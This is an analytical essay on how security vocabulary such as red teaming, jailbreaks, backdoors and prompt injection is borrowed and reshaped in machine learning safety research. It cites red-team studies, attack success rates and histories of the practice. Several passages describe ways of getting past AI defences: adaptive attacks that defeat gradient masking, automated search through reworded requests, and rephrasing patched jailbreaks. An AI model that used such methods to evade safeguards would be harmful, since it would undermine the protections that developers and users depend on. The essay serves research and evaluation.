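# How Security Terms Change Meaning in Machine Learning Safety Research

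## What a security claim says and how its words are borrowed

Machine learning safety researchers describe much of their work in terms that computer security specialists also use but may understand differently. They red-team a model by attacking it to find its faults. They look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's restrictions, and for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a chosen input pattern triggers. They use membership inference to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They also prove certified robustness, which means that no change to an input below a stated size will change the model's answer.

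Suppose a company writes, "We red-teamed the model before release." Someone who tests bank networks may picture a team imitating a particular attacker and trying to get into the company's systems by any route that worked, including deceiving staff or entering the building. A machine learning researcher may picture contractors, or a second model, asking the model for dangerous advice while someone counted how often it complied. If the company did only the second, its sentence is still true, but the bank tester may wrongly believe that someone tested the company's servers.

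### Five questions

Nobody can check a security claim until its author has answered five questions:

1. Who attacks, and with what access?
2. What is the defender protecting?
3. What counts as a breach?
4. How did the testers search for breaches, or how did they rule them out?
5. What does a pass allow anyone to conclude?

The first three roughly make up what security specialists call a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they know and can do, and what they want. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because claims about a defence should be falsifiable. The paper deals with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. If researchers call a defence "robust" without specifying a threat model, either no experiment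 can count against the claim or almost any experiment can, since an attacker without limits could corrupt the model's weights. A usable claim would be that the defence withstands any change to an image up to a size of 1.5 on one named measure of distance. An attacker who succeeds only with changes that are small on some other measure has learned something useful about the defence, but has not broken it.

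The answer to the second question can change what a result means. Critics of jailbreak research often point out that a jailbroken chatbot's instructions for building a bomb are naive and impractical, so the public is no worse off. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with the view of a security researcher, who considers the guardrail a critical property of the system and any attack that gets through it a security failure. The two sides can agree about what the chatbot wrote and still disagree about the result, because the critics are concerned with protecting the public and the security researcher with protecting the guardrail.

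Breaches can also reach different depths. Some robots plan with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of an action. An attacker might alter the simulator's internal state, its forecast, the plan, the robot's movement, or what actually happens to the people nearby. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) asks researchers to report success only up to the deepest level they have demonstrated. These differences make attack success rates hard to compare, because each rate is the share of attempts that meet the tester's own criterion. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing such rates directly across threat models or attack goals.

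Even with one criterion, the success rate depends on the denominator. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an attack that searches through a branching tree of reworded requests succeeded 8.75% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 5.02% against its predecessor, Fable 5. But Fable 5.1 also answered more of the matched adversarial prompts, 76.4% against 56.1%. Once the study adjusted for this difference, the rates were 12.1% and 9.7%, so a good part of the apparent gap came from how often each model refused.

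The same study shows why the fifth question matters. The success rate across all its attacks fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on the point release Fable 5.1. A customer who assumed that the Fable 5 result still held after this minor update would have put the success rate at about a third of its actual value.

### Tests, guarantees and the attacker who adapts

A tester who finds no breach can report how they searched and that they found none. A guarantee is stronger because it proves that no breach exists under stated conditions. People easily treat the first as the second, which may do little harm when the concern is accidents.

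Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A tester who tries a million inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and would need about three billion for a 95% chance. A fault that rare will seldom trouble anyone when inputs arise by chance, but an attacker chooses the input. Qi and colleagues note that a path to failure that would occur by accident one time in a million may work every time for an attacker who controls it. Machine learning is especially exposed because nearly all its algorithms rely on the assumption that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Papernot (2018) points out in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that adversaries look for inputs that violate this assumption.

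In symbols, let $f$ be the model, $x$ an input with correct answer $y$, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Ordinary testing estimates the average loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big],$$

whereas a defender facing an attacker who may move each input by a distance $D$ of up to $\epsilon$ needs

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

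The average can be estimated from a few hundred or a few thousand samples. Measuring the worst case requires finding a maximum, which is usually intractable, so testers run the best attack they have and report what it finds. That figure can only understate the true worst case, so a weak attack makes a defence look strong.

This is why security researchers insist on an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. The assumption goes back to Kerckhoffs, who argued in the nineteenth century that a defender should expect the enemy to know how the mechanism works and should rely on keeping only a small, replaceable secret, such as a key. Gradient masking shows what goes wrong without this assumption. Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which indicates which small change to the input would most increase the model's error. Some defences scramble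 that information, so the standard attacks fail even though all the inputs that fool the model still exist. An attacker who knows about the scrambling can recover the direction by querying the model and watching its answers, or build the attack on a different model and use it on this one.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured how much difference adaptation makes in prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source overrides an AI application's instructions. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate, averaged over the defences, was 21.7% under fixed attacks and 41.8% under adaptive ones. On a Llama model the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. More worrying for a buyer, the defences that did best under fixed attacks had attack success rates of up to 50% under adaptive ones. *The Attacker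 Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) had already found that none of 12 published defences held against strong adaptive attacks.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that one can observe a system to be insecure but never observe it to be secure, because the breach may not have happened yet. By this argument, even an adaptive test cannot show that a system is secure. Nor can anyone refute the claim that a given precaution is necessary for security, so precautions accumulate. Herley reports using a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. A demand for more protection, or to assume a more powerful attacker, therefore needs a reason beyond the fact that no observation has refuted it.

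A security proof avoids the problem only within its own assumptions. In the late 1990s, when the American standards agency NIST was choosing a new encryption standard, one candidate, a cipher named DFC, came with "provable" security. According to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round*, the proofs covered some forms of attack under a certain mathematical model, and other cryptographers then attacked reduced versions of the cipher using methods outside that model. DFC's designers conceded that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability", but maintained that it added something. That seems right, since the proof held but a reader who took "provably secure" to mean "secure" would still have been mistaken.

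A paper can claim both a proved guarantee and a measured result for one system, provided the reader can tell them apart. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) proves a boundary that prevents planted text from authorising an action or redirecting the operation under way. It also reports a defence that stopped 94% of a fixed suite of attacks. An adaptive attacker, itself a language model, failed to cross the boundary in 30 scenarios. If the proof and its assumptions are sound, the boundary will also hold against future attacks, but the 94% success rate carries no such guarantee.

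### Safety and security

The argument about averages and attackers is also the main reason for distinguishing safety from security. In the widest engineering sense, safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whether or not anyone intends it, and security is protection against people who try to cause harm or break rules. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates the two more sharply, by intent. It defines AI safety as the property of avoiding *unintended* harmful outcomes, and AI security as resilience against *intentional* attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Under this definition, a security problem requires an asset worth protecting, an adversary, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit.

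In their example, Alice worries that noise on the line will garble her message to Bob, so she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob recomputes it, and if the numbers differ, he knows something went wrong. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters messages deliberately, because she can compute a new checksum for the altered text and send both. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, which is computed from both the text and a secret key that Eve lacks. The two look much alike to Bob, since each is a short string that either matches or doesn't, but he can't tell from a matching checksum whether Eve altered the message.

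If a powerful adversary tries hard to make a system misbehave and cannot, Carlini and colleagues count that as strong evidence that the system is also unlikely to fail at random. But the absence of random failures does not show that a system can withstand an adversary, and *Towards Safe World Models* explicitly rules out that inference. A defence that attackers can beat may still be worth having. Qi and colleagues note that training and filtering reduce accidental harm even though jailbreaks get around them, and they ask evaluators to judge protection against attacks and protection against accidents separately.

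Not everyone separates safety from security as Lin and colleagues do. Qi and colleagues distinguish them by the direction of harm, with safety covering what a system does to the world and security covering what malicious outsiders do to the system. Under that definition, a jailbreak that leads to an injury begins as a security failure and ends as a safety failure. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under safety. By contrast, the US National Science Foundation's research programme *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* used "safe" more narrowly and excluded work on securing such systems against adversaries.

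The difficulty is plain in Chinese, which uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. In May 2026, Xingyu Zhao of Wuhan University suggested in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same") that scientists and engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保), a word familiar from diplomatic and public protection, for security (Zhao, 2026). Laws and published standards would keep their official names, and authors would add the new term beside them.

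Zhao's best example is a hypothetical self-driving car whose manufacturer argues that it has a mitigation for every hazard it has identified. An attacker could defeat this argument by bypassing the signature check on software updates and installing an update that changes a threshold in the car's perception system. If the review documents call both problems *anquan*, the reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis is complete and never ask for a threat model. Zhao gives no count of reviews that went wrong this way. He objects that Chinese researchers have to work out the difference between safety and security from context each time, not that they are unaware of it.

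He answers three objections. The first is that usage is already settled, and he replies that new papers and textbooks can adopt the change without altering old titles. The second is that *anbao* will not sound like a computing term to some readers, and he points out that "firewall" came from building and "sandbox" from children's play. The third is that safety and security are too entangled to separate, and he replies that with a single word for both, one cannot even state how a security flaw undermines a safety argument. The second answer also applies outside Chinese, because computing has always borrowed words, and many of the borrowings have done no harm.

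### How a borrowed word changes

Worry about loaded names in AI is about fifty years old. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized "wishful mnemonics", labels in a program that describe what the programmer hopes it does. A researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be shown, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott proposed renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the passage and extends the complaint to tests. A model that beats people on a "reading comprehension" dataset has been shown to beat them only on that dataset. Renaming works on security words too. If the company in the opening example had to replace its security term with G0034, it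 would have to describe what it did to the model.

McDermott ended by professing faith that other fields would prove to have equally bad faults if inspected, and at least one does. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* audited 24 security claims from 12 studies that derive encryption keys from biological data, and found none fully supported. The studies often had no attacker model, and several presented passing a battery of randomness tests as evidence of cryptographic strength. Passing shows that an output looks random, which doesn't stop an attacker who can reproduce it.

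UNDERSTAND is an everyday word, but most of the security terms already had a technical meaning when machine learning researchers adopted them. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, separate the two cases. They describe *suggestive definitions*, new technical terms that bring in everyday connotations without argument, and *overloaded terminology*, established technical terms that researchers use imprecisely or in contradictory ways. They also discuss *suitcase words*, Marvin Minsky's name for words such as "consciousness" that combine several meanings. Their examples of these faults include their own papers. They also say that loose use of legal terms misinforms policymakers about how easily engineers can build ethical requirements into a model, but they support this with examples and do not measure what any policymaker believed.

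Their examples, with a few others, show the ways in which a word can change as it moves.

- It can widen. A "generative model" used to be a model of the probability distribution of the inputs, or of inputs and labels jointly. Many authors now use the term for anything that produces realistic-looking data, including systems that cannot do the inferences the older definition would lead a statistician to expect.
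- It can narrow. "Disparate impact" belongs to a complex legal doctrine about discrimination, and in some machine learning papers it names a simple equation about a model's outputs.
- People can apply it to a different object. "Deconvolution" means undoing a convolution, a standard filtering operation. In deep learning it often refers to a transposed convolution, which in general does not undo anything.
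- People can put it to a different use. "Poisoning" a model usually means that an attacker tampers with its training. Papernot describes owners who poison their own models, so that a secret input will later identify a stolen copy. The technique is nearly the same and the purpose is the opposite.
- Two fields can share a word by coincidence. The kernel of an operating system is its core program; a kernel in machine learning is a function that scores how similar two data points are. Neither field took the word from the other.

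Coincidence is probably the least dangerous of these, since readers are unlikely to confuse a kernel that measures similarity with one that manages a computer's memory. Narrowing is worse because, as Lipton and Steinhardt remark, authors can hide a lack of progress by giving an unsolved task's name to something easier. A word's meaning can also drift gradually without anyone noticing. The paper that introduced "deconvolution" to deep learning did deal with deconvolution, but later authors extended the term to networks that don't perform it. By 2018, readers had to work out which operation a new paper meant by the word, and one group of authors had adopted "upconvolution (deconvolution)" to make their meaning clearer.

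## Red teaming

"Red teaming" had changed its meaning at least twice before anyone applied it to a language model. At first the red team played the enemy in a war game. Military planners later used the term for organised criticism of their own plans, and computer security specialists used it for break-ins that an organisation commissions against its own systems. Machine learning researchers took the term from computer security. Some critics who now ask them to go back to the original practice mean commissioned break-ins, while others mean organised criticism of plans.

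### From war games to ordered break-ins

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the team colours red and blue to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Its designers, Lieutenant Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son, used blue pieces for the Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. A red player's job was to act as Soviet commanders would, even if a better move was available.

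The use of "red teaming" to mean critique came out of intelligence failures. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli analysts reportedly agreed that Arab troop movements posed no threat. Afterwards, Israeli intelligence set up a unit, *Ipcha Mistabra* ("the opposite side"), to dispute prevailing assumptions. The US Department of Defense created formal red team units after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The US Army's University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth then developed a teachable method and trained officers to challenge assumptions and argue the contrary case during planning. This kind of red team can spend all its time asking whether the plan makes sense, without ever playing an enemy.

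By the 1980s, the US National Security Agency was using red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems. In the 1990s people also called such groups "tiger teams". After 2001 the work spread beyond computers, and a modern team may test the locks on a building or send deceptive emails to the staff. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes red teaming from penetration testing, in which experts actively look for holes in a system. A red team models an adversary and maps the system's weaknesses as that adversary would see them.

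*How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, dates AI red teaming to several years before the current generative models. But according to Majumdar and colleagues, when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity.

### Two ways to test a bank

Suppose a bank hires a red team to test its network. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes the practices such a team would follow. Before testing begins, the bank and the team agree on rules of engagement. These set out what the team may attack, what it must leave alone, which attacker it will imitate, what legal protection the testers have, and when anyone may publish the results. The team then uses intelligence about real attackers to profile the goals, resources and usual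 methods of the one it will imitate. If the bank mainly fears a gang that steals through its payment system, the team has no reason to spend a month on an attack that only a government could afford.

Next the team scans for machines and services it can reach and checks them for weaknesses. It exploits one, perhaps an out-of-date mail server, and tries to move from there to the payment system. Finally it demonstrates each flaw to the bank, makes a case for how serious it is, and works with the bank on repairs. If the flaw is in a product that other companies use, the bank or the team has to warn the maker.

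Now suppose the bank pays for a red-team exercise on its customer-service chatbot. In the crowdsourced exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, testers reached the model only through its programming interface and spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. They wrote prompts and read the replies, often with a goal as broad as uncovering "harmful" behaviour. In other exercises, a second language model writes the prompts and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) labels the replies. The developer may then use the failures to retrain the model.

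| Stage | Test of the bank's network | Typical test of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Bank and team settle the scope, limits and legal protection | Organisers give instructions, often broad ones |
| Choice of attacker | A particular group or type, with known goals and methods | Often anyone who can write a prompt |
| Scanning and analysis | The team looks for weak points across the whole system | None, since the testers start at the chat window |
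| Exploitation | The team uses the easiest way in and moves towards its target | Testers get the model to produce a forbidden reply |
| Reporting | The team demonstrates flaws, the bank repairs them, and one of them warns others at risk | The developer collects failures and decides what to publish |

Chatbot red teams skip most of what network red teams do before their first attack, but they look for harms that network teams normally ignore. Sinha and colleagues note that cyber red teams mainly worry about harm to the organisation, such as lost money or reputation. A chatbot can also damage a customer's mental health, or help a customer attack someone else's computer. Some teams test whether a model acts against its developers' intentions, in which case the model itself is the adversary. The closest equivalent in traditional security is the insider threat, an employee who turns against the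 employer. Few network testers can judge all of these risks, so Sinha and colleagues advise them to consult psychologists about mental harm, and chemists or virologists about weapons.

The bank can also expect less from repairs to an AI model. Programmers can often fix an ordinary software flaw with a small change to the code, but researchers have studied adversarial examples on image classifiers for over a decade and made little progress against them. Some conventional flaws are also hard to fix. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that routes internet traffic is insecure but too entrenched to replace. Engineers block the known exploits of such flaws and add other defences. With AI models, even a repair that works may not reach everyone who needs it. Researchers led by Milad Nasr told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its model.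 OpenAI patched the weakness, but Google later released models that had it too.

### What papers and companies report under the name

The most direct comparison of AI and cyber red teaming comes from the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Its 2025 report *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* reviewed 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. Sinha and colleagues, most of whom also wrote that review, chart which stages of an engagement the papers mention. Every AI paper reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported pre-engagement work, scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software. The cyber papers covered the stages better, though none described a team attacking an AI component.

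*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) reduces the institute's criticism to two faults: AI red teams concentrate on the model instead of the system around it, and they fail to connect their findings to real-world harm. The review complained that researchers try to make attacks more efficient, "often without thorough consideration of real-world impact".

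A literature review can count only what papers report, which limits what the zeros show. A researcher who invents a new way of phrasing a jailbreak has no client, and so no rules of engagement to report. All 99 papers attacked an AI component, but that means little because a paper that didn't would hardly belong in the group. The lack of any AI target in the 69 cyber papers may mean more, since cyber red teaming doesn't exclude AI, but it too could depend on how the reviewers sorted the papers.

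Companies describe broader work than the papers do. According to CSET, Google said its red teaming included attempts to steal a model and to plant backdoors in one, and NVIDIA said its red teaming covered the whole development process and used tabletop exercises. SC Media, a security trade outlet, reports that for each operation, Microsoft's team records the system, the actor it imitates, the methods, the weakness and the consequences. That is close to a full threat model, except that the actor may be an everyday user who doesn't intend to attack anything. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines the practice as third-party evaluation, which would exclude the work of Microsoft's in-house team.

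Feffer and colleagues examined public exercises and research described as red teaming. The six exercises they examined covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the models at the 2023 DEF CON event. All six turned up harmful behaviour, including some that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. None led a developer to withhold the model. Only three resulted in published examples of what the testers found, including one full set of 38,961 attacks. Outsiders often could not tell whether a developer had dealt with the risks, because there was no standard for reporting improvements.

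One survey sorted 104 research papers on red teaming by method. People wrote the attacks by hand in 20 papers and worked with AI tools in 42. Another 14 used an algorithm that keeps altering a prompt until the attack works, and 28 targeted a particular weak point, such as a language the model handles badly or a step in its training. The papers also made different assumptions about what an attacker can do. Some assumed an attacker who can only send prompts, while others assumed one who can tamper with the training data or run a copy of the model without its safety training.

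Feffer and colleagues also sort the 104 papers by type of risk, which is more debatable. They call a risk "dissentive" if people disagree about what it is and how bad it is, as with hate speech. A "consentive" risk is one that everyone recognises in any context, such as leaked private data or code for a phishing attack. Sixty-nine papers dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. From this, Feffer and colleagues conclude that researchers have spent too much effort on outputs that may be acceptable in some contexts. But phishing is a poor example of a consentive risk, since cyber red teams send phishing emails as part of their job. Feffer and colleagues do say that real risks lie on a spectrum, and their count shows that most papers dealt with harms whose definition a second tester might dispute.

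Feffer and colleagues are best known for asking whether red teaming is "security theater", a show of protection that reassures people without doing much. They think red teaming is a useful umbrella term for many kinds of evaluation, and that companies may be doing it well in private, but they object when people present it as the answer to every concern about a model's safety. They cite a survey by Schuett and colleagues of staff at laboratories trying to build artificial general intelligence, in which 98% of respondents agreed that such laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. Agreement was so high partly because the proposal didn't specify what the red teams would do. Feffer and colleagues therefore drew up a list of questions for organisers to answer, such as which version of the model the team will test, whether its resources match a real adversary's,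 and who will see the report.

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) bases its definition of red teaming on interviews instead of publications. In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, the researchers interviewed 28 people who attacked language models and talked about it online, including research scientists, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers had not set out to study "red teaming", but arrived at the term after asking people what they were doing and why, and tagging the transcripts. They define the activity as limit-seeking, non-malicious and manual, and as dependent on team effort and an "alchemist mindset". Curiosity and fun were the main motives, with some concern about harm.

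People who break into networks professionally would recognise the curiosity, but the limit-seeking is further from the older practice because, as Inie and colleagues acknowledge, most definitions of red teaming require a specific goal. They answer that it would be "quixotic" to take a precise definition from one field and expect it to fit a new activity in another. That is a fair defence of what their interviewees were doing in the first weeks of ChatGPT, but their own definition, which requires manual work, soon became outdated. More than half the papers in Feffer and colleagues' survey fit it badly because they used AI tools or search algorithms. The 2026 red-team study of Anthropic's Fable models, discussed in the first section, also used an automated search through reworded requests.

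### DEF CON, 2023

In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a "Generative AI Red Team" competition at DEF CON, a leading hacker conference. Thousands of people signed up to test eight language models from various companies. CSET describes the tasks as coaxing the models into behaving badly. One task was to make a model confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem, and another was to make it reveal a fake credit card number.

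A participant who got the card number showed that the model would disclose information the defender wanted kept secret. That could matter a great deal to the bank with the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether an intruder could reach the bank's payment records. The maths task hardly requires an attacker, because a child asking for homework help might get the same confident wrong answer by accident. If safety and security differ by intent, as Lin and colleagues argue, that answer is a safety problem when the child gets it and a security problem when a contestant elicits it on purpose.

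The format also limited what participants could find. According to Feffer and colleagues, each participant could complete only one task, and people short of time tend to choose easy attacks, so harder risks may go untested. Findings depend on the tools too. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives the example of a team testing a bank, which needs lockpicks to test the building but may look suspicious carrying them when trying to talk its way past employees. The DEF CON contestants had a chat window, which is useful for finding bad replies but not well suited to finding an exposed server.

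CSET reports that some experts compare this sort of prompting to stress testing, in which engineers push software to its limits, more than to a cyber red team's work. Some of the organisers acknowledged that their use of "AI red-teaming" was ambiguous, which is not the same as saying it was the wrong name. CSET thought the event was a good way to educate the public and hoped that a later one would include hacking. People at the event are very unlikely to have mistaken typing into a chat window for breaking into a network, but someone who only read that thousands of hackers had red-teamed eight models could more easily have made that mistake.

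### What 3,000 clean prompts establish

A company may want to turn a test into a number. Suppose it draws 3,000 prompts at random from the kind of chats its customers have, and none of them produces a harmful reply. If each prompt has the same chance $p$ of causing a failure, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

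$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.000998,$$

or just under 0.1%. (A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials.) If the true rate were higher than this, such a test would turn up at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

If the chatbot goes on to have 10 million chats, each about as risky as one test prompt, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures. The true number could be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out 10,000. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 10 million chats, the company would need about 30 million test prompts without a failure.

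The bound also depends on the people or programs that judge the replies. If they notice only half the harmful ones, the bound doubles to 0.2%, or 20,000 failures. It also covers only the mix of prompts that the company tried. Suppose the testers used 2,900 of their prompts to try to provoke insults, because that was easy, and only 100 on financial advice. The upper bound for financial advice is then about 3%, and quoting only the 0.1% bound for the whole test would hide that.

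The results of a random test don't apply to someone who searches for a rare prompt that causes a failure and then reuses it. Even an unskilled attacker can gain from persistence. If the model fails on 0.1% of random prompts, someone who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. An adaptive attacker, who uses each refusal to revise the next request, could do far better, and the random test doesn't measure how much better.

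When a red team finds no failures, the result is even harder to express as a failure rate, because red teams do not choose attacks at random. If 3,000 hand-made attacks all fail, the company has learned only that those attacks failed for those testers. This can be more useful than the random test if the testers were skilled and knew the defence, but no formula can convert it into a number of failures per 10 million chats. Likewise, the share of the 38,961 published attacks that succeeded does not measure how often an ordinary user would see a harmful reply.

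### Which practice should AI red teams return to?

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. They argue that a real attacker takes the easiest route, whether through the model or the software around it. Secure components can combine into an insecure system, and engineers can use the right controls to build a secure system from insecure parts, so a test of the model alone is weak evidence of whether the whole system is secure. Cyber teams already have rules of engagement, attacker profiles, disclosure procedures and well-maintained tools, while most open-source AI red-teaming tools are research code that nobody regularly maintains. Adding AI specialists to these teams would take fewer resources than building everything again.

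Opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software. Some want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate reward schemes for finding them, and some fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. Sinha and colleagues answer that cyber red teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected household devices. Their argument is strong when there is an attacker, but weaker when a chatbot gives a distressed customer bad advice, because there is no attack and so no easiest route of attack to look for. They would bring in a psychologist for such a case, but the attacker profile, which they consider central to the method, would be of little use.

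Walsh and colleagues, who also work at the Software Engineering Institute, tested a system-wide approach in a wargame. The system was a swarm of drones guarding the perimeter of a base, with AI models between the drones and a single human operator. The blue team listed the losses it had to prevent, worked back to the commands that could cause them, and chose defences. The red team followed a similar method with incomplete knowledge of the system and came up with 21 attacks. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful.

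Many of the attacks had little to do with fooling a model. The red team proposed stringing up wires less than a millimetre thick for the drones to hit, draining their batteries, and flooding the operator with alerts. One plan that worked used a decoy to draw the drones away from the real threat, since they left their route to investigate anything ambiguous. A plan to disguise intruders as friendly troops failed because friendly troops carried markers that the system could check. The players concluded that someone would have to test a third plan in practice, which was to use printed patterns to hide people from the vision model.

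A team with only a chat window would have found few of these. The wargame does not prove that the method was responsible, though, because no second red team attacked the same drones in the usual model-centred way. The wargame also comes from the same institute as the review that found the fault. Feffer and Sinha each worked on both the "security theater" paper and the case for returning to cyber practice, so much of the evidence on this side comes from a few overlapping groups at one university.

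Majumdar and colleagues also think that AI red teams focus too narrowly on models, and want to borrow from cybersecurity. But they think red teaming was originally about critical thinking, and that the adversarial contest is a departure from that. Their red team would start at the beginning of a project, before there was a system to attack, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, who might suffer if the system worked as planned, and what the system must never do. It would continue through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement, when old backups may still hold personal data. Managers and lawyers would take part as well as engineers. Much of what companies now call red teaming would become structured, automated testing, done alongside the red team's work.

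This would catch mistakes that no break-in could reveal, such as building a chatbot for customers who needed a person to talk to. But the work of a red team with such a broad brief would overlap with almost everything else a responsible company does. A buyer would then learn even less from the claim "We red-teamed the model" than they do now, unless the company also said which stages it had examined and what it had changed as a result. Majumdar and colleagues also warn that cybersecurity practices may not transfer well to AI, because AI systems behave probabilistically and depend heavily on the people around them.

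A third group is more concerned with who does the testing and who decides what counts as harm. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) wrote *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, to which Majumdar and Pendleton also belong. Digital Government Hub's summary of the report describes a position close to Majumdar and Pendleton's on critical thinking, but with more emphasis on public participation and on unequal power between those who build AI systems and those who live with them. On this view, involving thousands of outsiders was one of the DEF CON competition's better features, even if they did no hacking. Cyber red teamers have less need of the public because people usually agree that the outcomes they test for, such as theft from a bank's customers, are harmful.

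Gillespie, Shaw, Gray and Suh also argue that AI red teaming is a problem of values and labour as well as technique. Majumdar and colleagues cite them for the finding that most employees who red-team AI have limited knowledge of linguistic, cultural, historical, legal or ethical questions. Testers who spend their days drawing out violent or hateful text also face risks of harm like those of content moderators. Sinha and colleagues, who favour cyber practice, recommend limiting that exposure and offering recovery services. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers, but none published the full cost of an exercise, so an outside group planning its own would have to guess at the budget.

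## Jailbreak and prompt injection

The term "jailbreaking" was used for phones long before it was used for chatbots. Apple released the iPhone in 2007 with no way to install other companies' programs, and within months owners had found software flaws that let them do so. By exploiting such a flaw, an owner could get "root" access, the level of control that Apple had kept for itself, and could then install any program or change how the phone worked. The owner kept this access at least until the phone restarted, and some jailbreaks survived a restart. Apple usually fixed the flaw in a later update, so people who wanted to keep their phones jailbroken put off updating. Owners of games consoles did much the same.

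*Jailbreaking LLMs and Agentic Systems*, a conference tutorial by Hassani, Karbasi and Robey (2025), traces the language-model sense of "jailbreak" to consumer electronics. Jailbreaking a chatbot gives the user much less than jailbreaking a phone gave its owner. When the model refuses a forbidden request, the user finds an input that gets an answer anyway. This gives the user one answer but no control over the provider's computers, and the next conversation starts with every restriction back in place. The input may work again, which is the closest the user comes to a lasting privilege.

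The victim of a jailbreak is also harder to identify. When owners jailbreak their own phones, which American copyright rules have allowed since 2010, the maker loses control and perhaps some sales. The victim of a model jailbreak is usually outside the conversation, such as a person the user harms with the help of the answer. If the same answer is in any chemistry textbook, there may be no victim, although the user has still broken the provider's rule.

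Repairs also differ. Apple could correct the faulty code, which removed the flaw from every phone that installed the update. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, though researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. But such a fix may cover little more than the reported attack. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of published jailbreaks, so they rebuilt the underlying ideas in new words, and many still worked. On the subject of biological weapons, a human expert found ten attacks that worked reliably on the model Grok 4.3 and none that did on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects tested, the newer version was about as weak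 as the older one, or weaker.

### Whose instructions lose

Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own commands to the database separately from the data users enter. A language model has no such separation, because it reads its instructions and everything else as one stream of text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that "prompt injection is not SQL injection", partly because people who accept the analogy may expect a similar fix.

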